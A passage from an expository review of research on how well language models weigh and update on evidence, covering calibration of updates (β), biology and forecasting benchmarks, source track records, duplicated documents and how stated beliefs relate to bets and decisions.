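Here x is a group's average stated update, measured from the near-zero group, ψ is the update that the outcomes justified for that group, and the sums run over the other four groups. A β of 1 means the model's updates are the right size on average, a β below 1 means they are too large, and a β above 1 means they are too small. At β = 0.13, a model that states an update of 10 dB should update by only 1.3 dB. It multiplies its odds by 10 when the outcomes justify a factor of about 1.35, so starting from 50%, it answers 91% when it should answer 57%.

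Large updates dominate β because of the x² in the formula. If updates of 3 dB in either direction should have been 1.5 dB, and updates of 8 dB should have been 3 dB, β would be 0.39. That is close to the correct factor for the large updates (0.375) but too low for the small ones (0.5).

Economists use a similar test that compares forecasters' errors with their latest revisions. If forecasters raise a prediction from 100 to 110 and the result averages 106, they overshot by 4 after a revision of 10. The economists' coefficient is then −0.4, which corresponds to a β of 0.6. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) applies this test to a model that predicts the next values in a series of numbers. As people do, the model overreacted most when surprises in the series soon faded, and least in random walks, where the latest value is the best guess for the next one.

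A forecaster who always follows the latest value closely would produce this pattern, because doing so is right for a random walk but wrong for a series that soon returns to its average. A value of β therefore describes how a model handles one kind of evidence and may not apply to other kinds.

### Sixteen results for each hypothesis

Igoe and colleagues built their test, EDB-Bio, from 96,000 hypotheses in three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Whether a hypothesis counts as true depends on the result of a real experiment, which the model never sees. Instead, the model reads short structured summaries of up to sixteen related results, such as the same drug's effect on the same gene in another type of cancer cell.

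The test set was a further 6,000 hypotheses. For 768 of these, the models gave a probability before seeing any evidence and again after each of sixteen results, which makes 12,288 updates per model. They read the evidence from scratch each time and couldn't see their earlier answers.

In July 2026 tests at high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 74% of the time. But their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

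The test's artificial base rate probably explains much of this. In the original data, only about 9% of drug measurements and 10% of gene knockouts show a clear effect, but the researchers chose the hypotheses so that half are true. A model that gives such effects a low probability will therefore score badly. Answering 10% every time, for example, gives a Brier score of 0.41. Opus scored 0.338 and 0.292 in these two areas but 0.202 on genetic variants, where the source catalogue contains mostly positive findings.

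Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse. Rescaling each model's log-odds with two numbers fitted to other hypotheses in the same area worked better. It brought Opus to 0.200 and Sol to 0.206, but it requires hypotheses with known answers. On the drug hypotheses, Sol's rescaled score was 0.219. A simple statistical program trained on the numbers in the summaries, without gene, drug or cell line names, scored 0.221.

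β depends only on how a model's answers change, so a wrong starting point doesn't explain a low β. Every model had a β below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from 2025, when it answered without reasoning. Its updates were about eight times too large. The best was 0.89, for a model the researchers trained for the task. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between the two.

A model can overreact to each result and still move very little overall, because its updates can largely cancel out if it keeps changing direction. After all sixteen results, Opus had moved an average of 1.4 dB towards the truth, the least of any model, while Qwen3 without reasoning had moved 4.4 dB, the most.

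Each written probability was a single sample, so part of every update was random variation, which exaggerates the overreaction. If a model's updates were perfectly calibrated apart from random variation of the same spread, its β would be about 0.5. Averaging several answers at each step would show how much of the overreaction is real. But someone who asks a model only once also gets the random variation, so the low β still applies to them.

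β also leaves out every case in which the model repeats its previous answer. For the model with a β of 0.89, that is 68% of all cases. Many of these may be correct, since 88% of the results in the drug data are inconclusive, but β can't show whether the model ignored some results that mattered.

### Which results moved the models

Bioinformaticians ranked the kinds of evidence in each area by relevance. For a drug hypothesis, they ranked the same drug's effect in another cell line first, followed by the effect of a drug with the same mechanism, the effect of a different drug in the same cell line, a summary of the drug's effects on all genes and, last, an unrelated measurement.

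On average, all the models raised their confidence after supporting results and lowered it after opposing ones, but the size of their updates only loosely followed the experts' ranking of relevance. Even for the trained model that followed the ranking best, the correlation between relevance and update size was 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the area. An ideal reader wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because a relevant but inconclusive result deserves only a small update.

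The models departed from the experts' ranking in some of the same ways. On drug hypotheses, they all gave too little weight to drugs with the same mechanism. On genetic variants, the experts ranked results about the same gene and the same trait above results about the same variant and a different trait, but the models did the reverse. Igoe and colleagues note that the experts' ranking may be wrong. The outcomes could settle this by showing which kind of result better predicts whether a hypothesis is true.

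The order of the results had little effect on the frontier models. The researchers placed one strong result at different positions among nine neutral ones. Putting it first changed its effect by −0.27 dB for Opus 5 and by no measurable amount for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also showed the models a supporting result, a copy with the direction reversed, and then both together. The update from both together should equal the sum of the two separate updates. Sol missed this sum by 0.26 dB, Opus by 1.55 dB and Qwen3 without reasoning by 7.54 dB.

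The summaries give an effect and its statistical significance, but they leave out much of what makes real evidence hard to judge. A reader of a real paper also has to consider whether the researchers ran the experiment properly and reported it honestly. The analyst's report in the retention case was doubtful for that kind of reason. EDB-Bio tests whether a model can estimate how much one trustworthy measurement reveals about another.

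### Training on outcomes

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 96,000 hypotheses and their outcomes. When the model stated a probability p, it received a reward of

r = 1 − (p − θ)²

where θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The reward is one minus the Brier score for that answer, so honest probabilities earn the most on average. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

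The trained models are called Ibis0. One version writes a probability immediately, and another reasons first. A third, the classifier, outputs a number directly instead of writing text and was trained with a different proper scoring rule.

| Model | Brier score | Ranks a true hypothesis above a false one | β | What a stated 10 dB deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 0.334 | 66% | 0.13 | 1.3 dB |
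| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 77% | 0.89 | 8.9 dB |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% | 0.41 | 4.1 dB |

The classifier has the best Brier score of any model in the study, but its updates are more than twice as large as they should be. Random sampling can't be why the updates are too large, because the classifier always gives the same number for the same input.

Errors that barely affect a final probability can be large compared with a single update. Suppose a model puts a group of hypotheses at 80%, and 80% of them are true. It then reads an irrelevant result and moves half of them to 85% and the other half to 75%, regardless of which are true. Its Brier score only worsens from 0.160 to 0.163, but it has made updates of 1.5 dB and −1.25 dB where the evidence justified none, so β for these updates is zero. The classifier does respond to irrelevant features. For example, putting a strong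 result first increased that result's effect by 1.01 dB, the largest order effect in the study.

Much of the classifier's good score on genetic variants also came from its predictions before it read any results. It gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% at that point, and reading sixteen results added only 5 percentage points. More than half of the test hypotheses in this area concern findings that appeared as evidence in the training data, but removing such hypotheses from all three areas changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

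Training on two areas didn't teach the classifier to judge evidence in the third. Its Brier scores on the area left out were 0.23, 0.25 and 0.30, about the same as always answering 50%. It kept most of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in ranking. In every area, half of the hypotheses are true, so it may just have learned to centre its answers on 50%. The researchers didn't measure β in this test, so it's unclear whether better-sized updates carry over to a new area.

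Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models so that their confidence before answering would match their chance of answering correctly with the evidence they had, and would change when that evidence changed. The training reduced Brier scores by up to 60% on clinical diagnosis and questions that require combining several facts. Confidence in answering correctly is useful for deciding when to look for more evidence, but it doesn't show how much a given study should change confidence in a claim.

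A model that can predict which experiments will be informative could save researchers money. Igoe and colleagues used Ibis0 to choose which result to reveal next by estimating how much each one would reduce the classifier's uncertainty. The first choice reduced it by 0.155 bits on average, about 2.5 times as much as when Opus 5 or another model simply picked an experiment. But the classifier both guided the choices and scored them, and its probabilities shift too much in response to evidence, so some of the measured reduction may reflect that excess rather than real information. The method did only slightly better than Opus on the probability given to the correct answer.

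### When a model sees its earlier estimate

The models in EDB-Bio never saw their previous answers, but an assistant that follows a patient over several days might. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) studied this with the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points during each stay, eight open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters estimated the patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the current record alone and once with their own previous assessment added.

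In the main model, Qwen3-8B, seeing the earlier assessment increased the error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%. The error increased more often than it fell in all eight models. However, Qwen3-8B's estimates were poor even without the earlier assessment. Its Brier score was 0.281 without it and 0.284 with it, both worse than always answering 50%. Seeing the earlier assessment also raised its estimates by 9.5 points on average, which increases the error for every patient who doesn't need a ventilator. Part of the added error may therefore come from a general shift towards higher estimates.

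To see how Qwen3-8B handled new evidence, Zeng and Zhang altered the patients' breathing measurements and kept the earlier estimate fixed. A strong deterioration raised the model's estimate by 45 points on average, while a matching improvement lowered it by 26. Some of this difference remained after they accounted for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall. The remaining difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because equal changes in a measurement can have unequal likelihood ratios. It can't be checked against real outcomes, because the altered records have none.

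They also replaced the earlier estimate with an invented one and left the current record unchanged. Raising the invented figure from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points. The model therefore relied on a number that contained no information about the patient's history, although a real earlier estimate can contain useful information about it.

### Forecasts revised after news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared how models and people update their forecasts. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, uses 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. They took new comments on a question as a sign that something had happened, and searched for the news article that best matched each comment. This gave 1,613 question-article pairs. For each pair, a model made one forecast as of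 the day the question was posted, then another as of the article's date after being given a short excerpt from the article. The researchers compared the change between the model's two forecasts with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast.

They argue against judging updates by outcomes because doing so rewards lucky guesses. If the news justifies moving from 55% to 70%, a model that jumps to 100% looks better than one that moves to 70% whenever the event happens. This is a good objection to judging a single forecast, but not to a test like β. Over many such jumps, about 30% of the events wouldn't happen, which would show that the updates were too large.

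Yuan and colleagues tested three small reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series (2025), with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and three ordinary models of the same sizes. The models' forecasts changed in the same direction as the community's (up, down or not at all) in only 21 to 35% of cases. On average, they were further from the community's forecast after the news than before it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models mostly update too little, although the smallest reasoning model tended to overreact.

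The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the community 49% of the time, up from 34%, when asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand the news better than their probabilities suggest. But the two larger reasoning models chose "still" (no change) very often in this format, and that answer matches the community's whenever its forecast hardly moves.

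The human standard is imperfect because the community's change reflects everything that happened since the question was posted, while the model usually saw one excerpt. People may have moved further because they knew more. However, giving the models all the matched articles up to that date didn't improve agreement, which fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express changes smaller than about ten points.

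The researchers also rescaled the community's forecasts with a formula that leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%. The formula shrinks a rise from 50% to 90% into a rise from 50% to 70%, but leaves a fall from 50% to 10% about the same size. This makes it hard to compare the size of a model's shift with the size of the community's.

Studies of larger models on public events also report caution. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave models news sources and prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. For events that happened, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly gave less extreme probabilities than the market. Looking only at these events makes any cautious forecaster seem too cautious, since less extreme probabilities are more accurate when the likely event doesn't happen. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that recent news improved some forecasts and worsened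 others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours or the latest reports.

### Why one test finds overreaction and the other underreaction

Igoe and colleagues found overreaction in every model, while Yuan and colleagues found mostly underreaction. These results are compatible because the first study compares models' updates with outcomes, and the second compares them with people's updates. A model that moves by 3 dB on evidence worth 1 dB overreacts relative to outcomes, but it underreacts relative to people who moved by 5 dB. The people may themselves have overreacted.

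The evidence also differs. Most results in EDB-Bio are weak evidence about the hypothesis, while the articles in EvolveCast come from moments when forecasters saw something worth discussing. A model that changes its estimate by roughly the same amount whatever it reads would overreact to the weak results and underreact to important news. The results from the number series described above suggest something similar, since the model overreacted most where the latest value was least informative.

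EvolveCast measures changes in percentage points rather than log-odds, so a model that starts out very confident can look unresponsive next to people who started near the middle, even if both gave the news the same weight. Testing the same models on both kinds of evidence, measuring their updates in log-odds and judging them against outcomes, would show how much of the conflict remains.

### Leaving the arithmetic to fixed code

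If models misjudge the combined strength of many pieces of evidence, one remedy is to ask them only about single pieces. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this in *LEAP*. The system first sets a prior, using historical data where possible. The model then reads each piece of evidence in a separate conversation and rates in words how strongly it supports each possible outcome. Fixed code converts these ratings into likelihoods, keeps only one item from each source, and combines the remaining items with the prior using a version of Bayes' rule.

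The researchers compared this with the usual approach, in which the same model reads the same evidence all at once and writes a forecast. They tested five small or fast models from 2025 and 2026 on forecasting and web research questions. Accuracy improved for all five, and the Brier score for three:

| Model | Brier score, all evidence at once | Brier score, LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.231 | 0.237 |
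| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.297 | 0.192 |

On a subset studied more closely, LEAP had a Brier score of 0.206, compared with 0.269 for a model that read everything at once. Without the prior, LEAP scored 0.281, worse than reading everything at once. Giving the other model the same prior improved its score to 0.251, so the prior accounts for some but not most of the gain. Removing the check for shared sources worsened LEAP's score to 0.230, as one would expect if the code then counted the same report several times.

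LEAP doesn't show that models know how strong evidence is in decibans, because its designers chose the numbers behind the verbal labels. Those numbers also had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. Halving the strength of all the evidence raised the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.217, and doubling the strength raised it to 0.214. Doubling every update would halve β but leave the final forecasts almost as good.

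### Forecasting contests

By late 2026, AI systems were forecasting public events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

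Other contests have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, but it relies on human forecasts collected in 2024. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots were first, fourth and fifth on 20 August in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. AFP reported in October that AI systems finished in the top two places.

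A forecaster can rank high in a contest without judging evidence well, by relying on someone else's judgement. Many ForecastBench questions come with a current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. A program that copied the price would have outscored most of them without reading any evidence.

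Copying the price also means copying the market's updates, including the mistaken ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) describes news about the US Federal Reserve that moved the markets but hardly changed superforecasters' forecasts, which turned out to be right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this argument, and one example doesn't show how often markets make this mistake.

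Researchers could test updates directly if contests kept every revised forecast along with the market price at the time. They could then group the revisions by size and calculate β for bots and professionals on the same questions. Comparing each revision with the latest change in the price would show how much of it the forecaster had copied from the market.

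## Recognising reliable evidence and being moved by it

Outcomes can show that a model's updates are too large, but not which features of the evidence caused them. A model might respond to a source's track record, to how often a claim appears, or to whichever report comes last. To tell these apart, researchers measure how the model's response changes between two versions of a case that differ in only one feature. In a separate conversation, they ask the model about that feature directly, for example which of two sources has been right more often.

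The direct question is needed to tell whether a model that follows the worse source failed to notice the source's poor track record or noticed it and followed the source anyway, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to do with the analyst's suspicious interval.

### From relevance to named sources

In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave five models from 2023 pairs of web paragraphs with opposite answers to a contested question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. A paragraph's win rate was how often a model's answer agreed with it rather than with an opposing paragraph. They then had a Claude model edit the paragraphs and measured how the win rates changed. Compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective made little difference or lowered the win rate. Adding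 an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised it substantially.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the models relied too much on relevance and too little on the signs of credibility that people look for. The relevance effect is hard to defend, since stating the topic doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. But ignoring the references may have been reasonable, because a model can add references to a paragraph without doing any new research. The researchers also asked the models to rate how convincing single paragraphs were on a scale from 1 to 5, and these ratings were only weakly related to the win rates.

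The paragraphs came without a publisher, web address or date, so the study couldn't test whether models prefer reliable sources. Later studies name the source or give its track record, and often use invented facts so that models can't answer from memory. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

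They also asked the models directly which source was more credible, and compared the answers with the measured preferences in 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the measured one but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. Some exaggeration is expected, because a source can be clearly more credible without being much more likely to be right about one particular fact, but this doesn't readily explain the 38 reversals.

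### Swapping two track records

In *What Counts as Evidence?* (October 2026), Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios, with 24,000 requests per model. In one scenario, a trusted record gives the location of a binder at 10:00. Two observers later disagree about whether it was in the upper or lower cabinet at noon. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. The model has to choose which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. A second version of the scenario swaps only the observers' track records.

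The table shows results on the 300 most closely matched scenarios for the eight models that almost always named the more reliable observer. The last three columns give the percentage-point change in how often a model chose a particular answer.

| Model | Names the better observer | Swapping track records | Making the reports more recent | Changing the text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
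| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol could both identify the better observer, but swapping the observers' track records always changed GPT-6 Sol's choice and never changed Qwen3.8-27B's. The other five models, all small, identified the better observer less often. The swap shifted the choices of four of them by less than 9 points, and the smallest gave too few usable answers to measure.

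A larger shift isn't always better. Four correct reports out of eight is what guessing would produce, so that observer's report carries no weight. For the other observer, the rule for coin tosses, (k + 1)/(n + 2), gives an estimated reliability of 8/10. That observer's report is then four times as probable if it is true as if it is false, which is a weight of 6 dB. If nothing else favours either cabinet, the better observer's answer has an 80% probability of being correct. A model that has to choose a cabinet should choose the one that observer reports, so swapping the track records should reverse its choice every time.

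However, the 10:00 record is also evidence. Suppose a reader thinks the binder is five times as likely to have stayed in the upper cabinet as to have moved. The probability that it is in the upper cabinet is then 95% if the better observer reports the upper cabinet, and still 56% if that observer reports the lower one. This reader chooses the upper cabinet both times, so the measured shift is zero even though the belief has moved by 39 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat neither choice as correct. Asking for probabilities would distinguish this reader from a model that lets the two reports cancel out regardless of the observers' records.

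The high recognition scores also overstate how well some models understood the track records. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.5-27B never called their records equal, GPT-5.4 did so 4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 32% of the time. Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol almost always did, and they also responded far more to the swap than the other models with published results on equal records. Models that understand the records better may therefore also use them more. But there are too few models to establish this, and GPT-5.4 usually reported each observer's number of correct reports accurately even though it rarely called the records equal.

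The Qwen models answered without step-by-step reasoning, while the proprietary models ran on their providers' settings, so reasoning may account for part of the difference between them. Failure to follow the scenarios is an unlikely explanation, because when a trusted record gave the location at 14:00, all eight models chose that location at least 96% of the time.

### When it happened and when the model read it

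Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the reports described 08:00 or noon, and whether they appeared before or after the 10:00 record in the text. A report about 08:00 describes an earlier time than the trusted record and should rarely override it, while a report about noon could describe a later change. The order of the text should have no effect, because every event has a stated time.

GPT-6 Sol followed the event times almost perfectly and ignored the text order. Qwen3.5-27B responded to both by similar amounts, and its negative order effect means it favoured whatever it read last. InternVL3.5-14B, one of the small models, favoured what it read first by 39 points. GPT-5.4's average order effect of −13.8 hides a large difference between reports about 08:00 (−1.7) and reports about noon (−26.0), so the text order affected the model mainly when the reports deserved attention.

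### Restating the facts and adding a rule

To see whether models could use track records more, Zhang and colleagues added text just before the question in all 500 scenarios and retested three Qwen models. One version added irrelevant text of similar length. Two others restated the relevant facts, one in prose and the other as a list organised by source. The fourth combined the list with an instruction to consider each source's track record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of each event, and not to rely on text order alone.

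| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-27B: track records | Qwen3.5-27B: text order | Qwen3.6-27B: track records | Qwen3.6-27B: text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | −41.8 | 4.6 | −26.7 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | −16.0 | 0.8 | −11.7 |
| Facts in prose | 25.6 | −6.6 | 13.6 | −3.3 |
| Facts in a list | 25.2 | −2.1 | 17.8 | −2.2 |
| List and rule | 64.4 | −1.7 | 65.0 | −1.4 |

Restating facts already in the scenario added no evidence, but it made the track records matter much more. The rule had an even larger effect. Irrelevant text alone removed more than half of the order effect, so the restated facts can't account for all of that improvement.

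These models can use track records when given the rule, but that doesn't show that they give the records the right weight. The rule may even have caused an overcorrection. Repeating a report should make a model neither more nor less likely to choose the reported answer, and it hardly affected Qwen3.5-27B in the original scenarios. With the list and the rule, however, repetition made the model 17 points less likely to choose that answer.

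The smaller Qwen3.5-9B never shifted by more than 0.6 points when the track records were swapped, whatever text came before the question. The rule did make it respond more to independent evidence. A user who wants a model to take track records into account could try listing them just before the question. However, the experimenters' lists were accurate, and a model might make mistakes writing its own.

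### Why a copy should add almost nothing

When one report depends on another, their separate weights can't simply be added. For a first report E₁ and a second report E₂:

weight of both = weight of E₁ + 10 log₁₀ [P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not H)]

If a website republishes every story it receives, the copy will appear whether the story is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the copy adds 0 dB. If a website republishes 60% of true stories and 50% of false ones, the ratio is 1.2 and the copy adds 0.8 dB. By contrast, a second independent observer with a reliability of 80% adds another 6 dB.

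Zhang and colleagues tested this in three steps. They first repeated one report, then had a second messenger pass on the same report, and finally gave the second messenger a report based on separate evidence. The table shows how each step changed the model's choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Same report repeated | Second messenger, same evidence | Second messenger, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
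| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.3 | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

A model that uses one feature of evidence well may not use another well. GPT-5.4 comes closest to the ideal pattern here, although it hardly responded to track records. GPT-6 Sol followed track records completely, but it became less likely to choose an answer when a report supporting that answer appeared twice.

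The independence of evidence can also matter in one setting and not in another. In a separate set of scenarios, independent evidence shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points on average. The format may explain this, because if one reliable report already settles the choice, a second can raise the model's confidence but can't change its answer.

### Repeated and paraphrased documents

In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the models normally favoured a government agency over a social media user, but they preferred the user when the user's table appeared twice. This repetition shifted their answers by 30 points on average. The shift was 34 points when two different users each had their own copy of the table, but only 6 when both users were named above a single copy. In that last case, the models still favoured the government agency.

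The models were therefore responding mainly to the second copy of the text. Repeating the same user's table adds no independent knowledge, though a second user might have had some. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped but often didn't restore the original preference. Combining extra training with a prompt about credibility worked better in Gemma-3-4B. This cut the effect of repetition by 79% when a government source was compared with repeated information that had no source.

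Paraphrases can have the same effect as exact copies. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer to a contested yes-or-no question. The models changed their answer in 63 to 68% of cases when the documents came from different web pages, and in 70 to 77% when the documents were all paraphrases of one page. The models included Llama-3.1-70B (2024) and Qwen3-32B (2025).

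In Llama-3.1-70B, one or two distinct documents changed the answer more often than one or two paraphrases did, and paraphrases became the more persuasive of the two only as more accumulated. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have stated the argument more clearly than ordinary web pages do, which weakens the comparison. Rewriting the distinct documents in the same way would show how much of the difference comes from style.

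Naphade also asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each one in turn to check. The model named the right document in 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents. The task may have been hard because several documents had nearly equal influence, but users still can't rely on the model to identify the document that most affected its answer.

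### The same words in one record or four

Search software often splits a long page into several passages before giving it to a model. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested whether this affects the answer. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters received the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points.

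They also merged passages from four different documents into one record, which lowered the probability of the supported answer by 9 to 32 points. The software is partly responsible for this drop, because merging removes the sign that the passages came from separate documents. The model makes a clearer mistake when it gives one document extra weight because it is split into four pieces.

Much of the effect seems to come from the labels around the text. In a stricter version, both prompts contained six labelled records and were the same length, and only the placement of the words changed. The empty records still showed which side they belonged to, so a model that only counted labels would have responded to both prompts in the same way. The average effects were still positive for every model and dataset, but ranged from only 0.6 to 13 points.

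The direction of the effect can also vary. In a test with fictional products, Liu and colleagues wrote four passages in different styles from a single marketing brief. Presenting the passages as four records instead of one helped the product by 10 to 27 points in three models but hurt it by 4 in Mistral-7B. With passages based on four independent sources, separate records helped the product by 41 points in Qwen3-8B in one order and hurt it by 50 in the reverse order. The way evidence is presented can therefore have a large but unpredictable effect, as with the records and summaries of coin tosses.

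The same study tested models with one document, four exact copies of it, or four different documents, always alongside two documents supporting the opposite answer. The copies had 70 to 96% of the effect of the different documents. Different documents were at least slightly more influential for every model and dataset. This appears to conflict with Naphade's result, possibly because his main test included no opposing documents. When he added some, distinct documents regained much of their advantage in Llama-3.1-70B, though not consistently in smaller models. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ross and colleagues (2026) in which varied documents made answers much more accurate, while duplicates and paraphrases hardly helped.

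Telling a model to count copies only once doesn't reliably reduce their effect. It clearly did in Mistral-7B, by about 10 points, but it made little difference or had mixed effects in the other three models. Liu and colleagues recommend grouping related records before the model reads them, then removing exact duplicates within each group while keeping any new details. LEAP, the forecasting system with fixed code, similarly keeps one item from each source.

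The software then has to work out which records belong together. On the fictional product reviews, a search for matching text missed every group written from a single brief, while a tool that compares meaning found them all. But the text alone isn't always enough to tell whether records belong together. Two identical passages would be two pieces of evidence if two laboratories had reported the same result in the same standard sentence, but only one if both came from the same laboratory's press release, posted on two websites.

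### How a user words a belief

People also give models evidence by stating their beliefs, and their wording can suggest how much they know. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took facts that a model knew, such as the capital of France, and stated a false alternative in one of 19 styles before asking the question. They counted the model as persuaded only if it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one. The analysis covers 16 Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters.

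The most persuasive styles included appeals to authority, formal language, commands to remember the claim, emotional appeals and sentences written as if for a child. Models were less likely to accept a claim introduced with "might", phrased as a question or presented as someone else's belief.

Some of these differences make sense. A respected reference book deserves more trust than a brother's opinion, and the word "might" signals doubt. But talking to a model as if it were a child provides no evidence for the claim. Other results are hard to interpret as changes of belief. The prompt "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also unusually persuasive, but a model that then answers "London" may just be going along with the supposition.

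Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models were harder to persuade, while the Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions showed no such trend. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that never believed its users would get a perfect score. The test therefore can't show whether resistant models would accept a correction when the user is right, which is an important part of judging evidence.

A statement of belief is also evidence about the speaker. If a user says they believe something and then asks whether they believe it, the answer is yes even if the belief is false. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) found that ten open-weight models often got such questions wrong. When the user's statement began "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones. When it began "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points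 lower for true claims than for false ones. In many of their written reasoning traces, the models checked whether the claim was true, though the question was about what the user believed. Telling the models not to check facts narrowed the gap and improved their overall accuracy.

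## Stated belief and action after new evidence

To test whether a model acts on the beliefs it reports, researchers compare its stated probabilities with its bets, diagnoses, game moves and verdicts. For example, if a new scan raises a model's estimate of the chance of heart disease from 30% to 70%, its recommendation may need to change too. A doctor may want to know whether the model would order the tests that a 70% chance calls for.

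### Why belief and action can differ

An action depends on the stakes as well as on belief. Suppose treating a sick patient does an amount of good B, and treating a healthy one does an amount of harm C. Treatment is worthwhile if:

P(sick) / P(healthy) > C / B

If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold for acting is odds of 1/4, or a probability of 20%. If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80%. Two models that both give a probability of 50% can therefore make opposite choices while both acting on their stated beliefs.

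Thresholds also make it hard to compare changes in belief with changes in action. If the threshold is 20%, a rise in the model's probability from 30% to 60% (5.4 dB) doesn't change the decision, but a rise from 19% to 21% (0.5 dB) does. Some researchers address this by telling the model the stakes, as in a bet. Others look for patterns that should hold whatever the model's goals are.

### Bets computed from stated beliefs

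Pal and colleagues, whose diabetes experiment compared stated and computed posteriors, also asked their seven models from 2024 and 2025 to estimate probabilities for 366 open Metaculus questions. They then told each model the market's probability and gave it $100 to bet.

One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The market's probability was 45.4%, so a ticket that pays $1 if this happens costs 45.4 cents. A bettor who believes the probability is 55.4% should buy. If only the expected winnings matter, the best bet is the full $100. If the goal is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes large losses count more heavily, the Kelly criterion gives the best share of the money to bet:

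(p − m) / (1 − m) = (0.554 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) = 0.183

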